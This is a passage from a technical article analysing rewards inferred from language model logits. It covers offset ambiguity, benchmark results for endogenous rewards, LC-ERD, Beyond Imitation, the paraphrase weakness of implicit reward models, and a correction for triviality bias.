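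The assumption about the author is doubtful for ordinary text. It implies that the probability of a response grows exponentially with its reward, so a popular misconception would have a higher reward than a correct explanation that few people write.

The other theorem bounds how far a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward can fall short of the expert. This bound is proportional to H, while the bound for the original model is proportional to H². Since both are upper bounds, the theorem doesn't prove that the new policy is better than the original model.

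The theorem also depends on training without an entropy bonus. A soft agent trained on the endogenous reward at temperature 1 would reproduce the original model, because that model is already the optimal soft policy for the reward. Without the bonus, the best policy always writes the original model's most probable response, which is also the response with the highest true reward if the assumption about the author holds and the model is exact.

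### Adding 5 to the logits

Suppose a model answers a question with three tokens, "Paris", a full stop and an end-of-text marker, and gives them log-probabilities of −0.7, −1.2 and −0.3. Let V, the log-sum-exp of the logits, be 4 at the prompt, 6 after "Paris" and 5 after the full stop. The recovered rewards are −0.7 + 4 − 6 = −2.7 for "Paris", −0.2 for the full stop and 4.7 for the end marker.

Adding 5 to every logit in the context after "Paris" doesn't change the softmax, so the model writes the same text with the same probabilities. But it raises V in that context to 11, which lowers the reward for "Paris" by 5 and raises the reward for the full stop by 5. In general, adding c(s) to all the logits in each context s shifts the reward for a token by c(s) − c(s′), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c.

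| Change to the logits | "Paris" | Full stop | End marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.7 | −0.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 added after "Paris" | −7.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 added at the prompt | 2.3 | −0.2 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 2.7 subtracted after "Paris", 2.9 after the full stop | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Offsets that make V zero in every context | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −2.2 |

The ambiguity is worse for text than for most environments. Each context has only one predecessor, so an analyst can choose the offsets one after another to set the reward of every token except the last to any value. The fourth row, for example, puts the whole reward on the end marker. Next-token training therefore provides no evidence about how the reward is spread over a response. A real network's logits have a definite level in each context, but shifting that level doesn't change the training loss.

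The total is more stable. Adding up the rewards for a whole response gives

total reward = log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt) − V(end)

V(end) is zero for a finished response, and V(prompt) is the same for all responses to one prompt. The endogenous reward therefore ranks finished responses to the same prompt by their likelihood, regardless of the offsets. If a response is cut off midway, V(end) is the value of an unfinished text, so the ranking depends on the offsets again.

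### What the endogenous reward achieved

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. They read the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, so the test does not isolate the effect of next-token training on ordinary text. The table compares this reward with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the four trained reward models in the paper.

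| Part of RM-Bench | Endogenous reward | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7% | 69.5% |
| Mathematics | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Code | 53.2% | 54.5% |
| Safety | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| Average over difficulty levels | 70.2% | 70.1% |

The endogenous reward matches a trained reward model without further training. The best other training-free method, which prompts the same model to judge whether a response is good, averaged 64.6%. But the endogenous reward's advantage over the trained model comes entirely from chat, and in mathematics and code it is only slightly better than guessing.

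These scores don't quite test the theory, because Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, the weight falls by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03. With these weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so adding 5 to the logits after "Paris" changes the total by −5 + 0.93 × 5 = −0.35. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on offsets that training didn't determine. In their other experiments, the weight falls by 5% per token with no minimum, which puts over 90% of the total weight on the first 50 tokens.

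The reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt. It matched 77% of academic users' preferences with a system prompt for academic users, but only 30% with one for entertainment. This is useful for adapting the reward to different users, but it means a model doesn't contain one fixed reward function.

Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, which raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. They compared the result only with the original model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the content of the reward. In their sample solution, the original model starts writing Python code and makes up the code's output, which suggests that some of the improvement came from avoiding this behavior.

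### Methods that remove the offset

*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the inverse Bellman operator. It assumes that pretraining makes the logits satisfy the soft Bellman equation, and treats them as the model's soft Q-function. But this assumption doesn't determine a unique Q-function, because adding 5 to the logits in one context gives new logits that satisfy the same equation with a different reward.

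This ambiguity doesn't affect the reward that LC-ERD finally uses. For each question, the method samples 64 solutions, keeps those that pass a check and combines their logits into a "consensus" policy. It then adds a shaping term whose potential is V(s) minus β times the divergence between the current policy and the consensus. The values cancel, leaving

log π(a|s) + β[D(s) − γD(s′)]

where π is the original model and D is the divergence. The part in brackets is itself a shaping term, so for a fixed potential it can't change which policy is best, and Chen and colleagues themselves say that their decomposition preserves the optimal policies. It can still affect training, during which the potential keeps changing. On the MATH benchmark, the full method solved 65.2% of problems, compared with 58.4% without the potential and 46.2% for the original Qwen2.5-72B. Any information about which solutions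 are correct has to come from the check, because the logits reflect only which ones are probable.

*Beyond Imitation* removes the offset by dropping the value terms altogether. The paper concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example responses, and shows that this is IQ-Learn with γ = 1 and no penalty. The proof uses the same cancellation as above. The simplest reward is then log π, but log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total and the best strategy is often to stop early. The paper therefore subtracts the log-probability that an earlier version of the model gave to the same token:

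r(s,a) = log π_tuned(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

Here π_half is a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token gets a high reward if the second half of training made it more likely. When an overtime multiplier in a worked wage calculation was changed from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit got a low reward.

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples, then trained them further on this reward with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no critic. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' responses with those of the fine-tuned models. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where 50% is a tie.

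| Model | Checkpoint subtracted | Value terms kept | log π alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.0% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 53.9% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 63.5% | 50.6% |

Keeping the value terms only shapes the reward, so in theory it shouldn't change the best policy. In practice it reduced the win rate on every model, which the paper attributes to noise in the values. Of the discount factors tested, from 0.93 to 1, a factor of 1 (no discounting) worked best, although Li and colleagues had used 0.93 and 0.95.

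The last column weakens the paper's theoretical case. The equivalence with IQ-Learn supports using log π as the reward, but training on log π gave almost no improvement. The reward that worked subtracts the halfway checkpoint's log-probability from log π. This changes how complete responses rank, so the result is not a shaped version of log π. By Rafailov and colleagues' formula, it is the reward of an agent that is penalized for departing from the checkpoint. The same fine-tuned model is optimal for both rewards, but under different assumptions about the agent. Changing the checkpoint therefore changes the reward, and earlier or later checkpoints gave worse results.

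*Beyond Imitation* also has a theorem that the error in the reward is at most a multiple of the error in the policy. The theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, but the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without a penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover the fine-tuned model. The proof also assumes that the policy matches the expert exactly at the solution. Under that assumption, the "correct" reward is the one that minimises the penalty, which for a squared penalty is zero everywhere.

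### Why implicit rewards misjudge paraphrases

Offsets have no effect on comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt, but these comparisons can still be wrong. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model computes the reward from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit one uses the log-ratio β log(π/π_ref), as DPO does. Both started from the same language models and were trained on the same preferences with the same loss.

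In a simple test, explicit and implicit models learned to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

Razin and colleagues attribute this to how training changes the two rewards. Similar responses have similar internal representations, so raising an explicit reward for one tends to raise it for its paraphrases. An implicit reward can rise only if the response's own tokens become more probable, which makes other tokens less probable. Training a model to prefer "yes" can therefore lower the reward for "certainly". In a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed representations, they prove that an implicit model never does better than chance on tokens missing from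 the training data.

They repeated the comparison on realistic data with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind as training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
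| Mathematics | Same kind as training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did worst when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did better than explicit ones when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, so their weakness is specific to wording.

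Another possible explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, conflicts with a test by Razin and colleagues. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are much easier to check than to find. The implicit models recognised correct cycles in 99.3% of test cases but didn't produce a single one.

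These experiments concern rewards trained on preferences. The endogenous reward is not trained on them, but it also depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so it may well have the same weakness. If two responses mean the same thing, it gives a higher score to the one with the more common wording.

### Triviality bias

Favouring common wording does more harm when a model trains on the reward. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used log π from a fine-tuned model as the reward for writing tasks. The writing improved on average but became more predictable and formulaic, which they call triviality bias. This happens because the expected reward in any one context is a weighted average of the tokens' log-probabilities, which is highest when the model always chooses the most probable token.

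The bias appears when someone takes a reward inferred for a soft agent and maximises it without the agent's entropy bonus. A soft agent avoids the bias because the bonus exactly balances the pull towards probable tokens. A penalty for departing from the original model helps, but its weight is usually small. With undiscounted rewards and the weight of 0.01 that Li and colleagues used, a response that was twice as probable as another would become 2¹⁰¹ times as probable at the optimum, though real training stops far short of that.

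Wang and colleagues add a correction that favours tokens whose probability rose during fine-tuning:

log π_tuned + k(1 − π_tuned)^λ log(π_tuned/π_base)

Here π_base is the model before fine-tuning, and k and λ are positive constants. The factor (1 − π_tuned)^λ removes the correction for tokens that are already almost certain. For example, with k = λ = 1, suppose fine-tuning raises one token's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 and another's from 0.05 to 0.2. The first token's plain reward is 1.50 higher than the second's, but its corrected reward is only 0.41 higher.

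Wang and colleagues had three other language models judge which sentences were best in 10,000 texts. On average, the plain reward scored these sentences slightly lower than ordinary ones (−1.11 against −1.08), while the corrected reward scored them higher (−0.80 against −0.93). When each reward selected as many sentences per text as the judges had, the plain reward matched 20.7% of the judges' choices and the corrected reward matched 35.8%.

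The improvement after training was smaller. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average of nine writing scores was 72.3 after fine-tuning, 74.2 after further training on the plain reward and 75.9 with the correction. In mathematics, the corresponding averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Math were 44.1, 48.9 and 50.2. Language models also graded the writing, so some of the writing gain may reflect the graders' biases.

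The correction weakens the bias but doesn't remove its cause. The expected reward in each context is still a weighted average of fixed scores, so the best policy always chooses a single token, though not necessarily the most probable one. The correction also changes which responses are best, as Wang and colleagues intended, so it isn't a shaping term. The corrected reward therefore partly reflects their view of good writing and can't be read off the logits alone.
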